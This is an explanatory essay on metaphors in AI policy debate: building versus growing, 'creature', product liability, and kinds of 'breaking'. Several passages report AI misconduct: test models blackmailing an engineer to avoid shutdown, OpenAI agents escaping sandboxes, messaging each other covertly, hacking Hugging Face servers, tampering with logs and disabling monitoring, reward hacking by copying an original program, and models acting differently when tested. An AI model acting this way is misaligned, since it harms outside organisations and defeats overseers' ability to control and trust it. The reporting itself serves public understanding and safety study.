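# Metaphors in public debate about AI: building, breaking, races, genies and walled gardens

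## How a metaphor carries an argument

Politicians, companies, researchers and journalists use familiar metaphors to describe artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that most of their audience cannot inspect. They speak of building AI, of a race to develop it, of a genie, and of systems that break out of a sandbox. The name "AI" is also a metaphor. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021), a short research note, observes that the term rests on a comparison with the human quality of intelligence.

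These metaphors matter because they imply conclusions. Someone who accepts that a chatbot is an "assistant" has partly accepted that it works for its user and not for the company that sells it. Linguists have studied how metaphors do this since about 1980, and scholars of technology law have followed the effects on policy. Research on metaphors for AI has grown quickly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of that research, traces a shift from collecting metaphors, to criticising their social effects, to using them deliberately in teaching.

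### Source, target and mapping

Much of this work starts from *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003), first published in 1980. In it, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is part of ordinary thinking as well as of poetry. Their best-known example is argument as war. English speakers talk of attacking a position, defending a claim, shooting down an objection, and winning or losing. They also behave this way, treating the other person as an opponent and planning a strategy. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture where people treat an argument as a dance and aim for a balanced performance, which an outsider would probably not recognise as arguing.

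A metaphor describes one thing, its target, in terms of a familiar thing, its source. The mapping specifies which part of the source stands for which part of the target. An implication (Lakoff and Johnson write "entailment") is a conclusion about the target that follows only if the mapping holds.

In the metaphor "the economy is overheating", the source is an engine and the target is a national economy. Temperature stands for the pace of spending and price rises, and the safe limit stands for what firms and workers can produce. The operator is the central bank, which cools the engine by raising interest rates. The metaphor implies that someone should cool the economy before it breaks down, and most listeners will not notice that they have taken a view on monetary policy.

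The mapping is selective, though. Engine parts have no interests, so the sentence leaves out the people who lose their jobs or pay more on their mortgages when rates rise. It also leaves out causes outside the engine. If prices are climbing because a war has cut off oil supplies, higher interest rates will reduce spending without bringing back any oil. Lakoff and Johnson call this highlighting and hiding. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) argues that each metaphor hides more than it highlights, and that people need several inconsistent ones to grasp any abstract concept. English speakers treat ideas as children (somebody fathers one), as food (somebody digests one) and as money, without needing to reconcile the three.

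Speakers also use only some parts of a metaphor's source. In ordinary English, a theory has foundations but no corridors or plumbing. An opponent can take up an unused part and answer with the same metaphor. A headline reported the head of Anthropic, an AI company, as warning that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Making Science Public records that the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe responded by asking whether it might be better to move to a different path.

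Scholars disagree about how far the theory reaches. Lakoff and Johnson drew their evidence mainly from examples of speech, and their weakest step is inferring how people think from how they talk. On their analysis, anyone who understands "inflation has gone up" treats inflation as a substance and pictures more of it as higher. That may be so, but many people use the phrase without any sense of picturing something. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), a Cambridge researcher's proposal for classifying metaphors, collects the standing objections to the master list of metaphors that grew out of their book. Critics find that the list relies on intuition, favours Western and English-speaking cultures, and contains little about who gains from a metaphor. Several have asked for tests on large bodies of text and in experiments. Analysing a policy debate requires only the weaker claim that a metaphor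 makes some conclusions easy to draw and others easy to miss, whatever the speaker is thinking.

### Live metaphors, dead metaphors and analogies offered as evidence

People usually call a metaphor live if speaker and audience still notice it, and dead if it has become the ordinary word for the thing, like the leg of a table. Lakoff and Johnson use a test that is more useful for political language: a metaphor is alive as long as people reason from it, whether or not they notice it. They consider "wasting time" alive, however worn the phrase, because people budget time and charge for it as they do with money. They would call only isolated expressions dead, such as the foot of a mountain.

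A speaker who offers an analogy as evidence claims that two cases are alike in some respect and draws a prediction or a legal conclusion from the likeness, so an opponent can check whether the likeness exists. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives an example in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI. Plaintiffs who sued over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called them sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the training pictures and combine them. Others replied that the models store no such copies, and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Training looks like copying if the model is a collage tool, but if it is an inspector, training either falls outside copyright law or counts as fair use. Much of the collage analogy's force depends on whether the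 models store copies, which is a question of fact.

Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because research in cognitive science suggests that people process them in similar ways. The distinction is still useful when judging an argument, because a fact can refute an analogy, while people usually answer a metaphor with a rival image or a plain restatement.

Many AI terms, such as "agent", fall between live and dead metaphors. Early AI researchers used "agent" for any system that selects actions in an environment so as to do well on some measure. Companies now sell "AI agents", meaning AI systems that take actions over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. In everyday English an agent is a person, with intentions, who acts for somebody else. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coined the word "glosslighting"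 for using such terms in a way that benefits from the everyday meaning, then retreating to the technical one when somebody objects. "Alignment" works this way too. To the public it suggests harmony between machines and human values, but researchers often use it to mean a score on some stand-in for those values. The paper's definition of glosslighting does not require an intent to deceive, only foreseeable effects. That makes the charge rather easy to bring, since every science borrows words and some readers will always misunderstand them. The charge is most convincing where a speaker demonstrably switches between the two senses.

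### Agency in grammar

Agency is the power to act and choose, and speakers assign it largely through the subject of a sentence. Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer records, and the database disappears. Three different sentences can all be true of this event. "The model deleted the database" makes the AI system the actor and mentions no person. "The company's agent deleted it" keeps the system as the actor but gives it an owner, which prompts a listener to ask what the company had allowed the agent to do. This wording also recalls the law, where a person who appoints an agent often has to answer for what the agent does. "The database was deleted" names no actor at all.

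Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) treats such choices as a problem for lawmakers. Responsibility looks less clear if "the system decided" than if a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. The paper advises reserving "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects, and naming developers, deployers and operators in the text of the law. A statute would specify that a particular contractor runs a face-matching algorithm, instead of saying "AI verifies identity", and would state who trained the algorithm, on what data, and with what threshold for a match.

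Friendly descriptions of AI raise the same difficulty. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to phrases such as "ChatGPT helps the students" because they obscure the people who build and use the system. They would ask what a model is good for instead of what it is good at, because "good at" suggests that the model has skills.

This advice suits a face-matching program better than an agent that works unattended for hours. "The company deleted the database" is inaccurate if nobody at the company ordered or foresaw the deletion, and an investigator needs to know that the command came from the agent. A fuller report would say that the company gave the agent permission to alter live records, and that the agent issued the command that erased those records while it was clearing out duplicates. The agent's role does not excuse the company for giving it that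 permission.

### Five questions to put to an image

A metaphor assigns roles throughout a debate, much as grammar does within a sentence. Five questions help identify these roles in any metaphor for AI. The example of an overheating economy shows how each question works.

1. Who acts? An image can give agency to people, companies, states or the AI itself. In the engine picture the central bank acts, and everyone else is a moving part.
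2. Who answers for harm? Blame usually follows agency, but an owner may have to pay for what a dog does. Here it falls on the operator who let the engine run hot.
3. Can it be steered? This is the question of controllability, meaning how far people can direct, correct or stop a system or its development. The engine has one control, and it works.
4. Can it be undone? An engine cools and then runs as before. A firm that went bankrupt while interest rates were high does not reopen when they fall.
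5. What oversight follows? Oversight means checks on AI by people or institutions other than those who gain from it, or by its operators while it runs. An engine needs a technician watching a gauge, which leaves a parliament with little to do.

The third question needs to be asked separately about a system and about its development. A company may be able to switch off any model it runs, but no single company can halt the industry, so a metaphor that fits one situation can badly misdescribe the other.

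Different metaphors for the same object can lead to completely different answers. Maas notes that international lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. A rifle does not act, so the soldier who fires it is responsible for the shot. A combatant acts and can commit crimes. A child soldier also acts, but much of the blame goes to the adults who recruited the child. Each comparison leads to a different view of whether and how an army may lawfully use the weapon.

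### Fifty-five analogies and forty-nine frames

Maas's review is the broadest survey of comparisons for AI in policy debate. It sorts 55 of them into five groups by the aspect of AI they describe, and lists what each would bring to a policymaker's attention.

| Group | What it describes | Examples | A concern that one example raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, mind, alien | Black box: people cannot explain or fully control the system |
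| Operation | How AI works | Pattern-matcher, evolutionary process, foundation | Foundation: errors at the base spread into later products |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, legal entity | Animal: liability, and protection from abuse |
| Function | How people use AI | Adviser, judge, weapon | Judge: bias and due process |
| Impact | Side effects and risks | Pollutant, driver of catastrophe | Pollutant: the energy that training consumes |

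The list uses "analogy" loosely. For example, "generator of legal uncertainty", in the last group, is a plain description. The review also covers names for AI more fully than images of how AI develops. It mentions a race between states only as a concern that follows from treating AI as a strategic asset.

Maas identifies five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology. The first is invention and investment. Calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car. The second is research on a technology's effects, where the chosen terms help decide which disciplines get involved. The third is setting the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by emphasising the injuries, but this approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots".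 The fourth is policymaking, where a metaphor leads officials towards particular tools, though experiments suggest that this influence has limits. If AI is described as a product, for example, product-safety law seems to fit, but that law does not address risks that arise during development. The fifth is when legislators and courts extend old rules to new things by analogy, as they did with the internet and could do again in the collage dispute.

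The evidence for these effects consists mostly of case histories, in which it is hard to separate a metaphor from the interests behind it. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with, and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States, by contrast, ran a $1 billion military programme from 1983 to 1993 to achieve "machines that think". But the Soviet move away from the image of the thinking machine was itself a result of ideology, and how much the choice of image then added by itself is unknown.

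Daniel Stone's scheme is meant to give researchers who study political metaphor a common list of categories. They tend to invent their own for each study, so one writes "conflict", another "war" and a third "battle" for nearly the same thing, and their results can't be compared. Stone started with MetaNet, a database that continues Lakoff and Johnson's catalogue, split each of its 685 metaphors at the word "is" or "are", and grouped the borrowed halves by theme, by hand. War, battlefield and invading a territory went together under "war". Some metaphors fit more than one theme. "The future of a nation is the path of a boat" could have counted as a vehicle or as a journey, and Stone chose journey because movement seemed the most salient part. Stone then checked the draft against 82 published studies of political language and revised it where they drew finer distinctions.

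The result is 49 "narrative frames", made up of 22 main frames and 27 subframes, such as "quest" within "journey". Frames can blend while each keeps its own logic. Stone used only English-language publications and has not yet tested whether a second person would sort the same metaphors into the same groups, which is the most important test for a list meant as a common standard. In the method section, Stone also reverses the usual labels and calls war the target of "argument is war". The list has no frame named for breaking or escape, although both ideas are common in talk about AI.

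### Dismantle the metaphors, or choose them with care

Writers who agree that metaphors shape AI policy disagree about the remedy. Amber Sinha (2026), a contributing editor at the magazine Tech Policy Press, argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that good regulation requires dismantling the mythological language around AI, both fearful and utopian. Sinha wrote the article in September 2026, days after President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to call the technology "super intelligence". One of Sinha's main examples is "hallucination", the common word for a false statement by a large language model (a system trained to predict text, like those behind chatbots). In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, so the word suggests that the machine normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse. Sinha answers that the model performs the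 same operation whether its output is true or false, so the unreliability is part of how it works. Making Science Public adds that the word shifts blame from developers to models.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) asked people to stop talking about generative AI as if it were human in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy organisation EPIC. Bender and Inie also want to drop most humanlike vocabulary, but they accept what they call empowering metaphors.

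Maas doubts that people can do without metaphors, because analogies are deeply rooted in how people think and how courts reason. Even a definition without an explicit comparison frames the issue. Maas cites a survey in which AI researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while policymakers leaned towards definitions based on humanlike performance, a preference that may draw policymakers' attention to future threats. Maas proposes that before adopting a metaphor, people ask what other metaphor would have served, what the chosen one leaves out, and which regulators and remedies it favours.

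Sinha's essay partly supports Maas. It objects to talk of "rogue agency" in reports of an incident in which AI agents under evaluation got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet Sinha also says the agents bypassed barriers, harvested credentials and tampered with logs, and those verbs are hard to replace without losing what happened. Sinha's more sober description of a language model, as a text-prediction engine, has implications too. Maas lists "pattern-matcher" among the 55 analogies and notes that it can suggest fundamental limits. Such a description can be accurate and still leave people with a poor idea of what the system can do. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI language model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* recounts.

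Sinha's argument is stronger when it concerns particular words. A metaphor can be wrong when it implies something checkable, so Maas is too lenient in writing that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. If "hallucination" leads a hospital to treat false outputs as rare lapses, the hospital has a false belief about its software that a different word might have prevented.

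Programmable Mutter, a newsletter whose author favours seeing AI as a social and cultural technology, argues for using several metaphors at once. The essay compares a metaphor to an abstraction in software, which is useful because it leaves out information. Once people picture AI as a machine god, they can think only about whether the god will be kind. A second and third picture would bring back some of the other questions, even for readers who still believe in the first. Public debate can use several metaphors, but a statute has to settle on a definition. In the 1990s the United States based its export controls for "high-performance computers" on fixed thresholds that, according to Maas, treated the technology as far too static.

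## AI as something built, and the reply that it is grown

People usually describe AI development in the language of construction. Developers build a model on an architecture and put guardrails around it. Programmers give an AI agent a scaffold, the ordinary software that passes it tasks and carries out its commands. Other companies adapt a "foundation model" for their own products. Safety policies use the same language. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) calls an older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

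In the building metaphor, the developer is both architect and builder, the model is the building, and harmful behaviour is a defect. If the metaphor holds, someone chose the design, someone can check the result against the plans and replace the faulty part, and the builder pays for the damage if the building fails. Regulators find this picture easy to work with because governments have long inspected buildings and machines.

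Even the vocabulary of building fits AI only loosely. An architect's drawing shows where every wall goes, whereas a language model's architecture fixes how its calculations connect but leaves billions of numbers blank. A road engineer can inspect a whole guardrail for gaps, but nobody can do that with the filters and trained refusals that people call AI guardrails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that there are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model past its filters, and that developers can discover one only by trial.

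### Product liability for software

Lawmakers have relied on the construction image most heavily in product liability law, which makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products even if nobody was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* extends product liability to software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The system is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a list of warnings does not make a defective system safe.

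Suppose someone lets an AI agent tidy a home computer, and it deletes years of family photographs that a specialist then charges €2,000 to recover. Destroyed private data counts as damage under the new rules. The owner has to prove the loss, the defect and the link between them, but once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it fails to comply. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the owner need only show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the system works. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

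A company whose AI agent erased its customer database could not claim compensation under these rules, because only natural persons can claim and data used for professional purposes is excluded. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves either. In a LawAI review, Maas anticipated this weakness, warning that officials who think of AI as a product may overlook damage to fundamental rights that does not look like harm to a consumer.

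Unlike a finished building, software can keep changing after its maker releases it. The European Union dealt with this by broadening its legal idea of a product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Makers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but a software company cannot use that defence for software still under its control, including updates. If continuous learning changes an AI system substantially, the law treats the result as a new product, and the ten-year period for bringing claims restarts.

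As of 5 December 2026, these rules had not yet taken effect. They will cover products that reach the market from 9 December, and the 1985 directive will continue to govern earlier ones. National parliaments also have to write the rules into their own law. The law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had done so by July (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with drafts. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but the law firm Matheson reported on 4 December, in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), that the government had still not published a draft. Britain is further behind. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

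In 2017 the European Parliament observed that ordinary liability rules coped badly with robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes how the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill this gap in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. Product law, which legislators first wrote for physical goods, now has to cover much of this gap, alongside national laws.

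### Safety cases and staged reviews

Product liability applies only after harm occurs, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This leaves a gap during development. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In such a case, a developer could argue that the product rules do not apply, and even if they did, a company whose servers the model had entered could not claim under them.

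OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and began rewriting its safety rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, describes safety cases, or arguments from evidence that a system is safe. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore platforms. The paper also describes a review each time a model moves from research to use by staff, and another when it moves from there to release. These reviews resemble a building inspector's visits, first to the foundations, then to the frame, then before anyone moves in.

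A municipal inspector, however, does not work for the builder. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders made recommendations on safeguards, its top leadership could approve or reject them, and a committee of its board provided oversight. An inspector can also compare the concrete with the drawings, but no drawing specifies what a language model should contain. Its safety case therefore has to depend on monitoring, containment and behavioural tests, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

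### "Grown, not built"

The rival image, that AI is grown, starts from the lack of such a drawing. Amodei attributes it to Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the insides of AI models and likes to say that they are grown more than they are built. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions (water, light, perhaps a trellis) but cannot predict the exact structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction, called the second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Grown, Not Crafted". By 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* was quoting "grown, not built" as a stock phrase. People still mix the two images freely, as Yudkowsky and Soares do by using "builds" in their book's title.

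"Grown" refers to how a model gets its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. For example, a simple model might have one parameter, w, and predict w times its input. Suppose it is trained on a single example, in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1, which predicts 2. The squared error, (2w − 6)², is then 16. The slope of the error at that point is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so raising w will reduce the error. The program raises w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6. The next step takes it to 2.92, and after a few more it is very nearly 3. A person wrote the rule for taking steps and supplied the example, and the program used them to find the value of w.

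This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers use it to adjust a language model's billions of parameters together, at first so that the model predicts the next piece of a text, and later so that it does well in conversations and tasks. Anyone can see what the 3 is for in the toy model, but each number in a large model has its effect only in combination with many others, so you can learn almost nothing by reading one alone.

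*Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the book's online supplement, makes clear that Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that AIs are code running on computers. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they argue that the readable code belongs to the machinery that grows the AI, while the AI itself is the mass of numbers. This distinction explains a common quarrel. When critics say that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, some engineers take this as the false claim that nobody understands training, and object indignantly. Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they describe the tweaking as trial and error, because the gradient shows which way to adjust every parameter at every step.

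People who share the image draw very different conclusions from it. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that grown minds are likely to pursue strange aims that nobody asked for, with human extinction as a side effect. Amodei wants researchers to work quickly to understand the models, and asks governments for light disclosure rules. Calling AI "grown" doesn't settle this disagreement. Farmers don't design wheat, and breeders can't explain a guide dog's brain, yet both get fairly dependable results. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument that training a powerful AI is less like breeding dogs than it appears.

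"Grown" also suggests that nobody can look inside a model, which is only partly true. Anyone who has the model can read every number in it, but it is hard to say what the numbers do. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model that may contain a billion or more of them. Optimism about this research faded for a while. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that responded to vaguely religious text, or to text with no evident connection to religion.

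In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, reported that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. Preliminary audits of one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that roughly 90% of the units had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the work solid but partly oversold, and did not expect it to solve interpretability soon. Knowing each neuron's main function is still far from enough to predict what the whole model will do. But the progress is real. The word "grown" implies that models are opaque, and how opaque they are depends on the state of research.

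### A "real and mysterious creature"

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave the image a more frightening form in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech to a conference in Berkeley that October. He recalled seeing creatures in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light shows real creatures, and some people are spending tremendous sums to convince the public that they are only tools. He also imagined a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer. He was referring to tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in which a new version showed many more signs of recognising its own situation.

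In a preamble to the published text, Clark added that his argument does not depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware, only on something very complex happening inside them that developers can neither fully explain nor predict. This is a sensible position, but it removes most of what "creature" adds to "grown". A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is a serious problem for anyone writing a safety case, whatever the cause. "Creature" also suggests appetites and a life of its own, which the evidence in the speech does not establish. The story also makes disagreement look like denial, because the only people in it who doubt there is a creature want to turn off the light and go back to sleep.

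Even so, Clark did not use the image to excuse the company. In the speech he called the creature one "of our own creation" and urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor harm to children and publish details about misaligned systems. Maas's LawAI review lists "our creation" as a separate analogy that suggests a parent's duties.

### How far training can shape a model

The builder's image would be accurate enough for most purposes if developers could give a model whatever character they liked, no matter who or what set its parameters. Some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. In 2025 the company showed that models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*,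 traced the failure in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat, and it did not carry over to situations where the model used tools and acted by itself. They believe the model fell back in those situations on patterns from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one such test it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

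To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas resembling the test. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, it fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on these matched the best result from the test-like dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its conduct. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

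Building and growing are both poor metaphors for these results. A builder would expect direct repair to work best, but here it was the least efficient method. Growth doesn't explain why giving reasons helped, since plants don't respond to reasons. The paper's title suggests teaching, which fits better but also implies a pupil who understands. Kutasov and colleagues are careful on that point and admit that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

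The failed repair matters for safety cases because it made misbehaviour harder to detect while making it hardly any rarer. Training on scenarios like the test lowered the model's misbehaviour score on that test but didn't improve its conduct in separate audits. A reviewer who saw only the score would approve the model, like an inspector who passes a building because its cracks have been plastered over.

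Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team tried many variants of its training data to find a few that generalized widely. Developers evidently have a lot of influence over a model's character, but they cannot reliably predict how widely the effects of a given piece of training will generalize. As Kutasov and colleagues concede, their tests also cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations that nobody tried.

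### Whether "grown" excuses the maker

Developers make many choices about the AI they are said to grow. In Amodei's own account, they select the architecture, the kind of data and the training method. They also decide how much to test and whether to sell the result. A company could ignore these choices and use the image of AI as grown as an excuse, arguing that because nobody chose the parameters, nobody is to blame for what they do, any more than a farmer is to blame for a hailstorm.

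The law can hold people liable for damage done by living things. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the harm it does, without proof of carelessness. A tiger's keeper did not design the tiger and cannot explain its brain, but chose to keep it. Genetic engineering is a closer parallel to AI. The European Union's directive leaves in place national laws that make operators strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for damage caused by the properties of an engineered organism.

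Comparing AI to animals has a drawback for victims, though. Strict liability for an animal generally falls on its keeper, and a breeder who has sold it may be liable only for negligence. A company that runs a model on its own computers is both breeder and keeper. If it sells the model to a hospital, or releases the parameters for anyone to download, it could argue that someone else is now the keeper. Product law is stricter because a commercial manufacturer remains liable after the sale. Calling AI "grown" might therefore help developers most by shifting liability to their customers.

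Under the new European rules, the difficulty of understanding a grown system mostly helps the person it harms, because the complexity of machine learning is a reason for a court to relax the burden of proof. It could help the maker through one defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A developer might argue that no one can find a dangerous tendency among a model's billions of numbers. The injured person could answer that the defect is the unsafe behaviour, which tests might have revealed even if its cause inside the model remained obscure. Courts have yet to decide how the defence applies to AI, and member states may remove it for particular categories of product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew, so each advance in interpreting models narrows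 the defence, even for a developer that never used the new methods.

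## Breaking things, breaking rules and breaking out

People who argue about AI use "break" for very different events. A company in a hurry breaks things, a product breaks when it malfunctions, users break a model's rules, and an AI system breaks out of the place where its developer put it. Each use suggests a different culprit and remedy. In July 2026, people applied all four uses to a single incident.

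### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards on its public products. It kept the models in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct access to the internet, but the models could still fetch software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

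OpenAI gave the rest of the account that August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Since May, copies of a new research model had been leaving messages for one another in the package service and using flaws in it to reach the internet. In July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began looking for answers elsewhere. They got into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

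### A company that breaks things

Facebook's engineers used to work under the motto "move fast and break things". In a 2012 letter to investors, published with the company's plans to sell shares, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that a firm that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. The "things" were mainly Facebook's own software. In 2014 Zuckerberg changed the motto to "move fast with stable infrastructure", because fixing bugs was using up the time saved by moving fast. Critics have since used the old motto against the whole technology industry, and by "things" they mean privacy, elections and other people's livelihoods.

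In the motto the company acts, and it accepts breakage as the price of speed. The blame therefore falls on managers, and the remedy is to slow down. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe the July incident in much this way, as a series of decisions by OpenAI's staff:

- On 26 May a team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, and did not shut anything down.
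- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff judged that the evaluation could continue.
- On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had gained an administrator's powers over the package service. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- Between 10 and 13 July the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found the last copy of the models still running on 29 July.

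Facebook knew what it was breaking, but OpenAI adds that the leaders who dealt with the 5 July alert did not know what the other team had seen in May, or did not understand what it meant. This detail makes the episode look more like confusion than a gamble.

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. In July it announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and the training pause followed in August. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that in September OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had reportedly been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests.

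### A product that malfunctions

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, prefers the language of faulty products. In a conversation with the writer Yascha Mounk, he compared the models to a toy whose maker had not realised that children could choke on it, and the test to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. Kaplan thinks OpenAI was right to remove the safeguards, since that was the purpose of the test. He blames the people who designed and ran the test environment for what he described as incompetence and negligence. To extend his comparison, engineers may well cut a brake line on a closed track, but the test environment was like a track that opened onto a public road.

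Security specialists had said similar things in July. One of them, Martin Boone, argued that an isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026).

Blaming the test environment can suit a company too. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and got into another organisation's systems. The test environment belonged to a contractor. The Register reported this on 31 July and joked that the attacks were apparently acceptable because leaky test environments were the real problem.

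The usual remedy for a malfunction is repair, and the package service did have a flaw that its maker could repair. The models are harder to fix because training had rewarded what they were doing, and repairing the package service does not change that tendency. Axios describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but found a way to copy the original, and was rewarded for it. The test added to the pressure because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% came from that group. OpenAI says it is now training models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop.

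### A user who breaks the rules

The word "jailbreak" first meant an escape from prison, and was applied to phones before it was applied to AI. Soon after Apple released the iPhone in 2007, owners began removing its restrictions so that it would run software Apple had not approved, and called this jailbreaking. In 2010 American copyright officials exempted the practice from a law against circumventing digital locks. A chatbot jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

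Someone who jailbroke a phone was unlocking their own property, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually tampering with a service that someone else runs. So the blame falls on the user, and the remedy is to police users. A company can suspend the user's account or go to the police, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that it can do neither when the user runs an open-weight model at home.

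OpenAI itself had made the models less likely to refuse requests, so nobody jailbroke them in July. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) refers to a much-publicised claim of 1,200 "jailbreaks" by AI models. The word, which originally described something users do to a model, is applied here to something models do to their developer.

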